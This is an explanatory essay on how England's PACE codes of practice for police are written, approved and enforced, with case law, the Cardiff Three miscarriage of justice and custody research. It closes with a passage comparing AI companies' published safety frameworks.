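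Parliament has legislated only narrowly for polygraph tests. Since the Offender Management Act 2007, probation officers have been able to require some sex offenders to take them after release from prison. Later Acts extended this to terrorist offenders and, initially as a pilot, to domestic abusers. Some police forces have also tested suspects or registered sex offenders who agreed to it. No equivalent statutory scheme covers these voluntary tests, and forces have relied on their own policies and professional guidance. In 1979, members of the Royal Commission looked at how American police used the polygraph, but PACE did not regulate it. No English case on the scale of Confait has since forced ministers to return to the subject.

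### When a scandal leads to a statute

Most of these subjects had an authoritative finding that something had gone wrong, but only some led to an Act. Whether the police needed something from Parliament explains the difference better than such findings do. In the early 1980s they wanted wider and clearer powers, and in the 1990s they wanted lighter disclosure duties. After *Turnbull* and *Bridges* they could keep working under a court ruling, a circular or their own revised policies, so they had no pressing reason to ask for legislation, and ministers had a respectable reason to wait.

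Expert proposals helped, because MPs cannot easily turn a single bad case into a system of rules. Both royal commissions drew up such proposals before the Acts of 1984 and 1996. But Devlin had also produced a detailed scheme, with a draft rule for Parliament to enact, and Parliament did not adopt it once the judges had supplied a milder rule.

Forensic science fits this explanation least well. The police gained little from the 2021 Act, and a voluntary code was already in place. The Bill succeeded because hardly anyone opposed it and a backbencher was willing to use his rare chance to legislate. Such broad agreement made a bargain unnecessary, but it also left the reform without a backer powerful enough to speed it up, and the regulator waited about fourteen years for legal powers.

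## How is a police code written, and what legal force does it have?

PACE creates the main police powers and suspects' rights, and only another Act can change them. Under PACE, the Home Secretary issues codes of practice that set out how officers must use those powers and treat the people they hold. Notes for guidance in each code explain how to apply it.

The Act, a code and the code's notes all cover the treatment of a suspect in a cell. Under section 58 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, he must be able to see a solicitor within 36 hours, even if the police have grounds for delay. (Terrorism cases have separate rules.) Code C, which covers detention and questioning, entitles him in any 24 hours to eight continuous hours of rest, and to at least one main meal and two light ones. Under a note to the code, meals should come at recognised mealtimes where practicable. The government's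 web page *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) codes of practice* now lists nine codes, lettered A to I, on subjects ranging from street searches to the recording of interviews.

The notes have the least force. Under paragraph 1.3 of the current Code C, *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* (2023), the annexes are part of the code but the notes are not. Even so, some notes read like orders. Note 6ZA forbids officers to suggest that a suspect might be released sooner without a solicitor, unless the suspect asks. Paragraph 6.4, which is part of the code, covers only what an officer says or does "with the intention of dissuading" someone from getting legal advice. An officer who suggests this without meaning to put the suspect off has gone against the note but probably hasn't broken the code.

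### Why the Royal Commission divided the rules

The Royal Commission wanted every rule on the treatment of suspects to have a basis in statute. It thought that rules affecting a person's liberty or privacy, such as those on arrest, detention and searches, belonged in an Act of Parliament (primary legislation). The rest could go into subordinate legislation, which a minister makes under powers given by an Act. The Home Secretary would write these rules after consultation, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve them. The Commission's reason was that a minister could then change the details as experience or circumstances required, without a new Act.

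It proposed a code of practice for interviews as part of this second group, to replace "the vagueness of the Judges' Rules". The code might require breaks after set periods, stop officers questioning someone at night after a long day of interviews, limit how many officers could be in the room, and set standards for light, ventilation and seating. Officers would have some flexibility, but would need reasonable grounds for using it and have to account for doing so.

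The Commission preferred "rules whose breach can be clearly demonstrated", both when it happens and afterwards. A sergeant can tell whether a suspect has slept, and a judge can check the custody record months later, but neither can easily tell whether the questioning was oppressive.

This preference also explains why the Commission declined to regulate most questioning tactics. It wanted the code to ban violence, threats, torture, and inhuman or degrading treatment, but doubted that anyone could clearly define which other tactics were banned. A ban on bluffing, for example, might cover only outright lies about the evidence, or also an officer's failure to tell the suspect everything. The Commission also saw no point in banning explicit offers of bail in return for a confession, because people in custody often assume anyway that confessing will get them released sooner. It had more faith in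 teaching officers how interviews can produce false confessions.

The argument about bluffing is weaker than it looks, because a code could have banned only outright lies about the evidence and left the harder cases alone. Such a lie would still have been hard to prove in 1981, because the police rarely recorded interviews, but a tape would make it as easy to prove as a failure to give a suspect a meal.

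Code C now restricts tactics a little more than the Commission proposed. Under paragraph 11.5, an interviewer may not use oppression and generally may not volunteer what the police will do if the suspect answers, makes a statement or stays silent. An unprompted offer of bail for a confession would break that rule. But if the suspect asks directly, the officer may say what the police propose to do, provided the action is proper. The paragraph does not mention bluffing.

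The Commission could not always follow its own preference. It kept the old rule that questioning should normally stop at charge, although witnesses had complained that an officer could delay the charge by deciding the evidence was still too weak. The Commission accepted that only the investigating officer could judge this and saw no workable alternative.

Some of the strictest numerical rules in Code C also have loose exceptions. Officers can interrupt or delay a suspect's eight hours of rest if they reasonably believe that waiting would risk harm to people, unnecessarily delay the suspect's release, or "otherwise prejudice the outcome of the investigation". The last exception is almost as broad as the "hindrance" exception in the Judges' Rules, but the officer needs reasonable grounds, and the suspect must then get a fresh rest period.

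### Who writes the codes and approves them

Section 66 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* requires the Home Secretary to issue codes on stop and search, searches of premises, seizure of property, and the detention, treatment, questioning and identification of suspects. Parliament added powers of arrest to the list from January 2006.

Under section 67 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, as originally enacted, the Home Secretary had to publish a draft code, consider any representations about it and lay it before Parliament. He could then make an order to bring the code into force, but the order had no effect until both Houses approved it. Every revision had to go through the same steps.

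Parliament later made the codes easier to revise in three stages. The official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001* describe a new power to try out limited changes for up to two years. Section 11 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 amended the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* to rewrite most of the procedure. A 2017 Act then removed the duty to consult in some cases.

| Version of the law | Consultation on a revision | Parliament's role in a revision |
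|---|---|---|
| 1984 Act as passed | Publish a draft and consider any representations | Both Houses must approve |
| 2001 change | Still required for permanent changes | Trial changes take effect unless Parliament votes against them; permanent changes need approval |
| 2003 change, from January 2004 | Consult listed bodies and anyone else the minister thinks fit | The minister can ask for approval, or make the order and then lay it before Parliament |
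| 2017 change, from April 2017 | Not required if legislation makes the revision necessary and leaves the minister no discretion | Unchanged |

A new code still needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament, but section 67 now lets the minister choose whether they vote on a revision.

The 2003 change also ended the statutory duty to publish a draft. A minister must now consult bodies representing chief constables, lawyers and those who oversee the police. The Royal Commission had wanted the Home Secretary to consult judges and people with medical and psychological expertise as well as the police. Judges, doctors and psychologists are not on the current list, although a minister can add them.

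The 1984 Act had already departed from the Commission's design. The Commission wanted the rules themselves to be subordinate legislation, but under PACE the code is a separate document, and a short order brings it into force. The order that revised six codes in October 2013 was two pages long, according to its catalogue entry, TSO's *The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (Codes of Practice)* (2013). When Parliament does vote, it can accept or reject the order but cannot amend the code. PACE also used codes more than the Commission had planned. Parliament put the powers to stop and search people in Acts, as the Commission wanted, but left much of the guidance on using them to a code.

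### What happens after a breach

Police officers must comply with the codes. Other people whose job is to investigate offences or charge offenders must "have regard" to any relevant provision, meaning they must consider it but may depart from it for a good reason. Since December 2002, this weaker duty has also applied to civilians to whom chief officers give certain police powers. Parliament later extended it to police volunteers.

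Under section 67(10), a breach of a code does not "of itself" make anyone liable to criminal or civil proceedings. An officer who forgets a suspect's refreshment break commits no crime and owes no damages for that alone, though hitting a suspect is an assault whatever the code requires. The Royal Commission had also rejected a general offence of breaking the rules. There is a good argument for this when a code covers bedding and ventilation as well as access to lawyers, because criminal liability for every lapse would be absurd. Such liability might also have led ministers to keep the rules vague.

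The Commission expected "an appropriate civil remedy", along with supervision and discipline, to help guarantee access to a solicitor, but section 67 provides no such remedy for a breach of the code.

The codes get most of their legal force from section 67(11), which makes them admissible in all criminal and civil proceedings and requires a court to take into account any provision relevant to a question before it. Courts had no such duty under the Judges' Rules. A judge who takes a provision into account can still find that breaching it made no difference. The duty covers the provisions of a code, so it does not strictly extend to the notes.

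### One right in four texts

The right to see a solicitor shows how the layers fit together. The table sets out how the rule changed, using section 58 as it stood in July 2020.

| Text | When police could refuse or delay access | Who decided | What officers had to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' Rules, 1964 | If access would cause "unreasonable delay or hindrance" | The police, with no set rank | Nothing specific about a refusal |
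| Royal Commission's proposal, 1981 | Only for grave offences, on reasonable grounds to fear specific harms | A sub-divisional commander or above | The suspect's decision, and the grounds for any refusal |
| Section 58 of PACE | Only for indictable offences, on reasonable grounds to believe that access will cause specific harms | A superintendent or above | The request, its time, and the reason for any delay |
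| Code C, 2023 | As in section 58, with extra limits | As in section 58 | The request, the action taken, and any reasons the suspect gives for declining |

The specific harms include interference with evidence, injury to other people, and alerting suspects who are still at large. The Commission's version required only that access to a lawyer "may lead" to one of these, but section 58 requires the superintendent to have reasonable grounds to believe that it "will". The police still decide whether the exception applies, but they must give a reason that a court can later examine. *The right to legal advice* (Clark, 2007), a magazine article on confession evidence, starts from *R v Samuel* (1988), in which the defence challenged an interview that followed an improper refusal of access to a lawyer.

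The Commission would have left the right to legal advice in the subordinate rules, where a minister could revise it, but Parliament gave it a stronger position by putting it in PACE itself. Section 58 originally let police delay access to advice only for "serious arrestable" offences. A later Act extended this to all indictable offences, which include ordinary theft, from January 2006.

Much of what makes the right to a solicitor useful is in Code C rather than section 58. Section 58 helps only a suspect who asks for a solicitor, but the code requires officers to tell him that he can. Under the code, officers generally cannot interview a suspect who has asked for advice until he has received it, and he can have the solicitor with him in the interview. As the Commission had recommended, Annex B forbids officers to delay access on the ground that the solicitor might advise silence. If they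 fear that a particular solicitor will pass on a message, they must let the suspect choose another.

The notes do not always match these rules. Under paragraph 6.6(b), a superintendent can let an interview start without the solicitor if waiting would cause one of the listed harms. Note 6G suggests that it may also apply when one client's consultation would unreasonably delay another suspect's interview, which is not one of those harms. Since the note is not part of the code, the paragraph should prevail, but an officer in a hurry might rely on the note.

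The Commission warned that "a right without the resources and organisation to give it effect is worthless". It estimated that solicitors would cost about £30 million a year if they sat in on every interview about an indictable offence, or £6 million if one suspect in five asked for them. Legal advice is now free under Code C, but people held for some minor offences usually get it only by telephone (Note 6B). Pattenden and Skinns, in *Choice, privacy and publicly funded legal advice at police stations*, conclude that this restriction is lawful, but report that some stations had nowhere for suspects to make the call without risk of being overheard. Section 58 of the Act gives suspects the right to a private consultation. Note 6J describes privacy as fundamental, but also says that a private call may be impractical because of a station's layout. Such a note cannot change the Act, but it can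 affect how much privacy officers regard as enough.

### Speed against scrutiny

The treatment of 17-year-olds shows that a code can be revised faster than an Act. PACE originally treated them as adults, so officers did not have to find a parent or other "appropriate adult" to support them. After the High Court ruled on the issue in 2013, the Home Secretary revised the codes to extend this support to all 17-year-olds, according to the Home Office's *Factsheet 12 PACE*. Other differences were in the Act itself, so revising a code could not change them. Parliament changed the provisions on detention and bail from October 2015 and made further changes from April 2017.

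The revision was probably part of the October 2013 order, which the Home Office made on 16 October, laid before Parliament on the 21st and brought into force on the 27th. Parliament had six days' notice and no vote. The speed helped teenagers, who would otherwise have waited about two more years for an Act, but a minister could have used the same procedure to weaken a protection.

Ministers have often allowed more scrutiny than section 67 demands. In late 2017 the Home Office consulted on changes to the recording of interviews and the treatment of suspects who attend voluntarily. The Justice Gap's *Recording interviews with body-worn cameras* reported defence lawyers' fears that portable cameras would encourage officers to question people away from police stations, where no custody officer would protect their rights. The consultation closed in December. TSO's *The Police and Criminal Evidence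 Act 1984 (Codes of Practice)* (2018) records a draft order in May 2018 and the final one in July. Under Code C, interviewers who doubt whether a place is suitable should now consult a sergeant, but this instruction appears in a note.

A revision of the stop-and-search code took about three months to get through Parliament. UK Parliament's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (Codes of Practice)* lists a draft in October 2022, a Commons committee debate in December and a Lords debate in January 2023. The revised code took effect a week after the Lords debate. In February 2023 ministers used the 2017 exemption to revise a code without consultation, but they still asked both Houses to approve the order.

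Even a vote gives Parliament only limited control. Hansard's *Draft Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (Codes of Practice)* (2023) records a committee of MPs considering one order that revised five codes and introduced a sixth. The MPs could not approve the new code while rejecting a change to another.

The objection to ministerial control therefore depends on what a code contains. Few people would want an Act of Parliament to settle when officers serve meals, but the objection is stronger for the right to have a solicitor in the interview room. As section 67 is worded, a minister could remove that right from Code C without a vote, although the courts would probably test the change against section 58 and human rights law. Parliament could prevent this by moving the right into the Act and leaving the practical arrangements in the code.

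## What enforces the police codes, and did they change police conduct?

A court can act on a breach of the codes only if someone brings a case before it, and most people who pass through a police station never contest a trial. The Royal Commission therefore relied mainly on controls inside the station while the police were still holding the suspect. It expected good supervision to work better than review by a court, "often long after the event". It also ruled out routine monitoring by outsiders, so the police service remained responsible for making officers follow the rules.

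### Controls inside the police station

PACE created the post of custody officer, normally held by a sergeant. Custody officers look after suspects' rights and welfare and must ensure that their colleagues follow the Act and the codes. They may not take part in investigating the people they hold. Because they are not trying to build a case, they should find it easier to refuse investigators who want evidence.

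The custody officer first decides whether to detain the suspect. If the police cannot yet charge the suspect, the officer can authorise detention only if he reasonably believes it is necessary to secure or preserve evidence, or to obtain it by questioning, as Dehaghani (2017) explains in *Automatic authorisation*, a study of two custody suites. Douglas Hurd, speaking for the government in 1984, told MPs that this meant necessary, "not desirable, convenient or a good idea".

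The custody officer then opens a custody record, where officers log events, such as a request for a solicitor, and the reasons for any delay. In *No defence*, the law professor Ed Cape describes the record as a way to make the police more accountable and their use of powers more transparent. An inspector reviews the detention after 6, 15 and 24 hours. A superintendent can extend it from 24 hours to 36, and after that the police need a warrant from magistrates.

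Suspects have two further protections in the interview room, the recording and the solicitor. A recording settles what people said, but it helps the suspect only if somebody listens to it later, whereas a solicitor can object during the questioning.

### Discipline, complaints and civil claims

The Royal Commission wanted any breach of the rules to count as a breach of the police disciplinary code, and Parliament agreed. Under section 67(8) of the original *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, an officer who failed to comply with any provision of a code was "liable to disciplinary proceedings".

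This lasted thirteen years. Section 37 of the *Police and Magistrates’ Courts Act 1994* provided for the repeal of section 67(8), and the annotated text of section 67, *Codes of practice* (2007), shows that the repeal took effect on 1 April 1999 under the Police Act 1996. Since then, a breach has not been a disciplinary offence in itself. A force can still treat it as misconduct, but it has to show that the conduct fell below the general standards that apply to officers.

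The section of the 1994 Act that repealed section 67(8) also ended a rule that had protected officers from a disciplinary charge if a court had already convicted or acquitted them of the equivalent crime. The effect of repealing section 67(8) depends on how often forces had used it. Ministers in the 1970s could not say how many officers had faced charges for breaking the Judges' Rules, so there is little reason to assume that discipline had ever been a strong deterrent.

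The Commission also wanted annual inspections and a complaints system that the public trusted. Nev Kemp, the chief officer who leads on custody nationally, told Baksi in 2024 that forces now face unannounced inspections. In 2023 the police introduced scrutiny panels with independent members, which now examine custody in most areas. Inspectors and panels can find patterns of bad practice, but they are less useful to a suspect who needs immediate help.

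The Commission saw a civil claim as the only redress for people the police never prosecuted. It hoped that better records would help them prove, for example, that officers had wrongly refused them a solicitor. But section 67 does not allow a claim based on a breach of a code alone. Stone (1995) observes in *Exclusion of Evidence under Section 78* that if police wrongly refuse access to a lawyer or fail to keep proper records, the suspect's only remedy apart from having the evidence excluded is a formal complaint.

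### The argument over excluding evidence

Some witnesses told the Royal Commission that none of these controls would work unless courts automatically rejected evidence that the police had obtained by breaking the rules. The Commission considered three possible reasons for rejecting such evidence: it might be unreliable, losing a case might discourage the police from breaking the rules, or citizens might have a right to fair treatment, in which case the state should not benefit from violating it.

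All but one of the Commission's members opposed a general rule of automatic exclusion, mainly because a rule that works only at contested trials would protect very few people. Police arrest only a minority of the people they stop and search, and never prosecute many of those they arrest. Most defendants plead guilty, and only some of the rest challenge how the police got their evidence. The ruling would also come long after the officer's mistake.

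The Commission also looked at the United States, where courts had used an automatic exclusion rule for more than half a century. It found no clear evidence that the rule deterred the police. It thought American courts had taken on the task of deterrence partly because the country had so many police agencies, with little central control. England had a common discipline code, one responsible minister and a central inspectorate. The Commission expected automatic exclusion to cause more disputes and delays at trial, and to let some plainly guilty people go free over minor lapses.

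The Commission recommended automatic exclusion only for statements that the police had obtained through violence, threats of violence, torture, or inhuman or degrading treatment. For other breaches of the interview code, the judge would warn the jury that acting on the confession could be dangerous and that they should look for independent support. The Commission expected senior officers and prosecutors to seek other evidence before taking such a case to court. A minority also wanted automatic exclusion when officers broke the special rules for juveniles and people with a mental handicap.

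The argument from numbers is weaker than it looks, because an officer about to question a suspect rarely knows whether the case will end in a contested trial. A rule that applies only at trial could therefore still affect how he behaves in every serious interview. Contested cases are also where a false confession is most likely to send an innocent person to prison for years. Supporters of the disciplinary argument told the Commission that giving judges any discretion would weaken the deterrent, since an officer could break a rule and hope for a lenient judge.

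Automatically excluding evidence whenever police breach a code would work badly with codes as detailed as the present ones, because serving a suspect's meal late could end a murder prosecution. The Commission's alternative depended on effective discipline, but Parliament later repealed the provision that tied discipline directly to the codes.

### What the courts did with sections 76 and 78

Parliament gave courts stronger powers than the Commission had proposed. Under section 76 of PACE, if the defence argues that the police may have obtained a confession by oppression, or through something said or done that was likely to make a confession unreliable, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they did not. If it fails, the judge must exclude the confession, even if it may be true.

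Section 78 gives judges discretion to refuse any prosecution evidence if using it would make the trial too unfair. In deciding, they take into account how the police obtained it. According to Stone, the government added this section late in the Bill's passage, when Lord Scarman was leading an attempt in the House of Lords to insert a stronger provision.

The wording of section 78 left open how much it had changed the law. In *R v Mason* (1987), one of the earliest cases, the police had no direct evidence against a man they suspected of arson. They falsely told him and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprints on glass from a bottle of inflammable liquid, and he confessed. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, but said that section 78 only restated the power judges already had.

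*R v Samuel* (1988) gave the section more force. Samuel confessed to a robbery after the police had charged him with burglary and wrongly refused him a solicitor. The Court of Appeal called access to legal advice "one of the most important and fundamental rights of the citizen" and quashed the robbery conviction because the trial judge had not properly considered excluding the confession. The court did not require proof that the confession was unreliable.

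In *R v Alladice*, decided the same year, the police had also wrongly refused a robbery suspect a solicitor, but the court upheld the use of his confession. Alladice had testified that he knew he could stay silent, and the case summary *Regina v Alladice* records the court's view that he was well able to handle the interviews. The judges therefore thought a solicitor would have made no difference. The Lord Chief Justice added that they would readily have ruled the confession out if they had found that the police acted in bad faith.

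*Alladice* helped officers who refused a lawyer to an experienced suspect, but *R v Walsh* soon limited its effect. Officers had refused Walsh a solicitor, failed to record the interview properly and prevented him from checking the record they wrote up later. According to another case summary, *Regina v Walsh (Gerald Frederick)*, the Court of Appeal found these breaches "significant and substantial" and held that good faith did not excuse them. It quashed the conviction because nothing supported the trial judge's view that the breaches had made no difference.

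The courts have used "significant and substantial" as a threshold ever since, but they do not always exclude evidence when a breach meets it. Stone concludes that bad faith matters most, then whether the breach affected the outcome, then the breach itself. In one drink-driving case, police followed a motorist onto his own driveway and made him take a breath test, knowing that they had no power to do so there. They told him that he could sue if they arrested him wrongfully, so the prospect of a civil claim evidently did not worry them. The court rejected the evidence, including a later test at the station, and the police lost the case.

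Judges have repeatedly insisted that their aim is a fair trial and that punishing the police is for others to do. In practice the difference is often small, because an officer who loses a conviction may learn the same lesson whatever the judge's reason. But officers cannot predict with much confidence how a judge will rule. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Confessions, Unfairly Obtained Evidence and Breaches of PACE*, still states that each case depends on its own facts and that the courts have resisted attempts to limit their discretion.

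Excluding evidence also does the least to enforce some of the clearest rules. Stone thinks missed meals or breaks are unlikely to lead to exclusion on their own. A court is more likely to act if a suspect was refused a solicitor or an interview record is missing. Custody officers and inspectors therefore have to enforce many of the code's most precise rules without much help from judges.

### The Cardiff Three

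In February 1988 a man murdered Lynette White, aged 20, in a flat in Cardiff's docks area. That December, almost three years after PACE took effect, South Wales Police arrested her boyfriend, Stephen Miller. Detectives questioned him for about 13 hours over five days and recorded every interview, filling 19 tapes. They kept his solicitor out of the first two interviews, but the solicitor attended the rest.

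Miller denied involvement more than 300 times. *R v Paris Court of Appeal Judgment 1992* (2009) describes officers shouting at him on tape 7 what they wanted him to say. His solicitor sat through it without objecting. Less than an hour later, two milder officers persuaded Miller to concede that he might have been at the flat while on drugs and forgotten it. He eventually made statements that the prosecution used as admissions that he had stabbed the victim. A psychologist later assessed his IQ at 75 and his reading age at eight.

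In November 1990 a jury convicted Miller, Yusef Abdullahi and Anthony Paris of murder. No scientific evidence linked any of them to the flat, and the main eyewitnesses had changed their stories so often that the prosecution accepted they were discredited. The trial judge had admitted Miller's confession after listening to tape 7 only up to page 17 of the transcript, before the shouting began on page 20.

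The appeal judges heard more of the tape and were "horrified". In December 1992 they ruled that the interviews were oppressive under section 76, and would have been even for a suspect of normal mental capacity. They quashed all three convictions, because Miller's confession might also have turned the jury against the other two men.

DNA evidence identified the real murderer, Jeffrey Gafoor, in 2003. He pleaded guilty and said he had acted alone. Horwell (2017), in *Mouncher Investigation Report*, an official inquiry, reports that prosecutors charged 13 officers in 2009 with offences including conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. The first trial collapsed in 2011 because the prosecution believed the senior investigating officer had ordered the destruction of documents. The police found the documents seven weeks later, after all the accused officers had been acquitted. Horwell blamed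 poor management by police and prosecutors and found no bad faith.

Nearly every safeguard that reformers had wanted after the Confait case was available in Cardiff. Miller had a lawyer for most of the interviews, the interviews were taped, and the police had to follow a statutory code. None of this stopped the officers from shouting at him. The tapes made it possible to correct the injustice, because the appeal judges could hear what had happened instead of relying on notebooks. Fisher had no such recording when he misjudged the Confait confessions. Even with the tapes, the courts took four years from Miller's arrest to free him.

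### Did more suspects see a solicitor?

Researchers have counted requests for legal advice more often than any other effect of PACE. The table uses the studies collected in *The justice lottery* (Pleasence, Kemp and Balmer, 2011) and that paper's own figures for 2009. The last row comes from *Analysis of electronic custody record data* (Kemp, Kent and Farrall, 2023).

| Period | Asked for a solicitor | Consulted one | Places studied |
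|---|---|---|---|
| Before PACE | Under 10% | Under 10% | Various |
| 1987 | 25% | 21% | 32 stations |
| 1988 | 25% | 19% | 10 stations |
| 1990 | 24% | 18% | 12 stations |
| 1991, after the code changed | 32% | 25% | 12 stations |
| 1993–94 | 37% | 32% | 10 stations |
| 1995–96 | 40% | 34% | 25 stations |
| 2007 | 60% | 48% | 2 stations |
| 2009 | 45% | 35% | 44 stations |
| 2019–21 | 60% of adults not recorded as vulnerable | Not known | 8 forces |

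Requests for legal advice more than doubled when PACE came in, and outright obstruction seems to have fallen sharply. In 1979, Softley's observers saw police refuse a third of requests, though the sample was very small. A Home Office study of more than 5,500 people held in March 1987, which a minister summarised in Hansard (1989), found that police had delayed access to advice in about 1% of cases. If that means 1% of everyone held, police delayed roughly one request in 25.

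The codes do not explain all of the improvement, because suspects got several things at once: a statutory right to a solicitor, a requirement that officers tell them about it, free advice, and rotas of local solicitors to provide it at any hour. The figures do not show which of these mattered most.

Many officers also kept lawyers out less openly. Sanders and three colleagues studied ten stations in 1988 for the Lord Chancellor's Department. In about two fifths of the cases they observed, police used one or more "ploys" to discourage or prevent suspects from getting legal advice, according to Statewatch's *New PACE Codes of Practice and duty solicitor arrangements* (1991). An officer might say that the suspect did not need a lawyer, or that waiting for one would mean staying longer at the station. In about a tenth of the cases where a suspect did ask for a solicitor, nobody made even a first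 telephone call to find one.

The solicitors also had failings. Many gave advice only by telephone, even when the police were about to interview their client, and a large share of the advisers who attended in person were clerks or legal executives rather than qualified solicitors.

The government responded by revising Code C from April 1991. Officers now had to tell suspects, orally and in writing, that legal advice was free and that they could ask for it at any time, and had to remind them at the start of each interview. The new code also banned officers from saying or doing anything intended to dissuade a suspect from getting advice. It dropped the statement that a suspect need not use the right immediately, because research suggested that the wording led people to put off asking and then face questioning alone. Statewatch criticised the Home Office for consulting widely on the first draft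 but mainly the police on the changes that led to the final one.

Brown, Ellis and Larcombe (1992), in *Changing the Code*, compared police custody before and after the code was revised. Requests for legal advice rose from 24% to 32% of suspects, and consultations from 18% to 25%. The study had no comparison group of stations still using the old code, but the request rate had barely changed in the previous three years, so the new code probably caused much of the increase. It is less clear whether requests rose because police used fewer ploys to discourage them. Brown and his colleagues found that suspects asked less often after two or more ploys but more often after a single one, perhaps because one clumsy attempt at dissuasion makes a suspect suspicious.

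The treatment of 17-year-olds provides better evidence that the wording of a code matters. Until 2013, officers did not have to call an appropriate adult for them. Pleasence and colleagues examined 30,921 custody records from 2009 and found that requests for legal advice dropped between the ages of 16 and 17, then took years to recover. In the records for 2019 to 2021, 84% of 17-year-olds asked for a solicitor, compared with 82% of 16-year-olds. Other things had changed too, including a pilot scheme that presumed children would have a lawyer, but the earlier drop had appeared at exactly the age when the old requirement for an appropriate adult ended.

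The overall rise since 2009 is harder to interpret. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the police now arrest fewer people, and for more serious offences, for which suspects have always been more likely to want a lawyer. Use of the right still depends on where the police take someone. In 2009 the request rate ranged from 32% to 62% across the larger stations. In one building with two custody suites, 45% of suspects asked for a lawyer in one suite and 52% in the other. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for differences in the suspects and their alleged offences, so the staff on duty are a likely explanation.

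### Changed practice or better paperwork?

Academics disagreed about PACE almost from the start. The criminologist Robert Reiner called it the "single most significant landmark in the modern development of police powers". McConville, Sanders and Leng argued in 1991 that PACE had made little difference, because officers had fitted the new procedures into their old way of building a case. Custody officers told the three researchers that if an arrest was lawful, detention simply followed. Two earlier studies, including one by Irving and McKenzie, had found custody officers reasonably independent of the investigation.

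Later research on the decision to detain mostly supports the sceptics. Dehaghani spent about three months in each of two custody suites and made more than 200 observations. She never saw a custody officer refuse to detain someone, and most gave the question little or no thought. Some told her they had refused in the past, but that detectives would then take the matter up the ranks to a superintendent, who could overrule them. One said his seniors had reviewed his refusals and upheld them. Her findings are tentative, because she was studying vulnerable suspects and did not ask every officer about detention.

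Larger samples show a similar pattern. Kemp and colleagues found that custody officers refused detention in 0.8% of cases across eight forces. They also describe inspectors' reviews as perfunctory, citing earlier research, and found no spike in releases of children around the 6-hour and 15-hour reviews.

Even if refusals are rare, the check may prevent some arrests, because officers who expect a refusal may decide not to make them. In 2012 a revised code on arrest required more scrutiny of whether each arrest was necessary, and Kemp and colleagues report that the number of adults arrested then began to fall. But Dehaghani saw custody officers approve detention almost automatically, and sometimes help the arresting officer find grounds for it, so deterrence probably does not explain most of the 99%.

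The treatment of vulnerable adults shows that police can follow a rule without achieving its purpose. Bucke and Brown's Home Office study of 25 stations, *Police custody* (1997), found that appropriate adults attended for about two thirds of the people officers had initially treated as mentally disordered or handicapped. Custody officers rarely explained the role to the appropriate adults. By 2019 to 2021, nearly every adult the police recorded as vulnerable had an appropriate adult. But the police recorded only about 7% of adults as vulnerable, while clinical interviews in earlier research suggested that 39% of adults in custody had a mental disorder that would qualify. One force identified 3% as vulnerable and another 17%, probably more because police practice differed than because the people arrested did.

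Both sides therefore have a good case about different parts of the system. PACE clearly changed what happens when a suspect asks for a lawyer or a detective wants to use a confession, because a solicitor, a recording or a judge can expose a breach. It changed much less where one officer has to judge another's work, as in decisions to detain, reviews of detention and the identification of vulnerable people.

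Commentators were similarly divided at the Act's fortieth anniversaries. Michael Zander told Baksi in 2024 that the Act and codes were an "immense step forward" that had ended gross police misconduct. Cape agreed that trials had become fairer, but said the codes were weakly enforced, especially when a suspect pleads guilty and no judge examines what the police did. The solicitor Matt Foot said that officers still broke the rules or pushed them to their limits, and that half the people at police stations had no lawyer.

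The protections have also weakened since 1986. *Keeping pace* (Hardcastle, Paul and Cape, 2026) blames changes in the law, the design of police stations and the changing role of custody officers, among other things. A 1994 Act, for example, allows courts to hold it against a defendant if he relies at trial on something he did not tell the police. Cape had earlier complained in *No defence* that the layout of some new custody suites prevented lawyers from speaking to the custody officer or looking at the custody record. The number of duty solicitors fell by 26% between 2017 and early 2024, according to the Law Society, although the government reported a small recovery after it raised fees.

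The Post Office scandal shows that a code may achieve little without people to enforce it. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own subpostmasters over losses that its faulty Horizon computer system had reported, and PACE and its codes applied to those investigations. A barrister instructed by the public inquiry found that for a significant period the Post Office's policies were not good enough to ensure that investigators complied with PACE and the codes. Paul Marshall, who represented some of the subpostmasters, told Baksi that investigators had bullied them into false confessions without a lawyer present, and that the Post Office "still got its convictions".

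## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept to it?

PACE's checks were weakest where one officer had to judge another's decision. AI companies likewise judge themselves under their safety frameworks. But the frameworks are public, so outsiders can see what the companies promised and how those promises have changed.

### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In a May 2026 document on how its practices fit new laws, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

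| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; early work on AI that evades control |
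| Tests | No fixed list; the company sets out its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months | Automated tests, with closer study by experts where needed | "Early warning" tests, meant to give notice before a model reaches a threshold |
| Response | Keep or improve existing protections; some further measures are only goals or depend on rivals | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Stronger security, and a reasoned case for safety before release |
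| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review bodies |
| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting trustees with no financial stake in the company | Company leaders, advised by the same group | The company |

Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly the same lower threshold for weapons, which is met when a model can give significant help to people with basic technical training. OpenAI and Google DeepMind track cyberattacks, which are not among Anthropic's four thresholds.

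Automated research is harder to define. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if one year brings as much AI progress as the company would otherwise expect in two, provided automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a similar test of speed, but its "High" level comes much earlier, when a model has the effect of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

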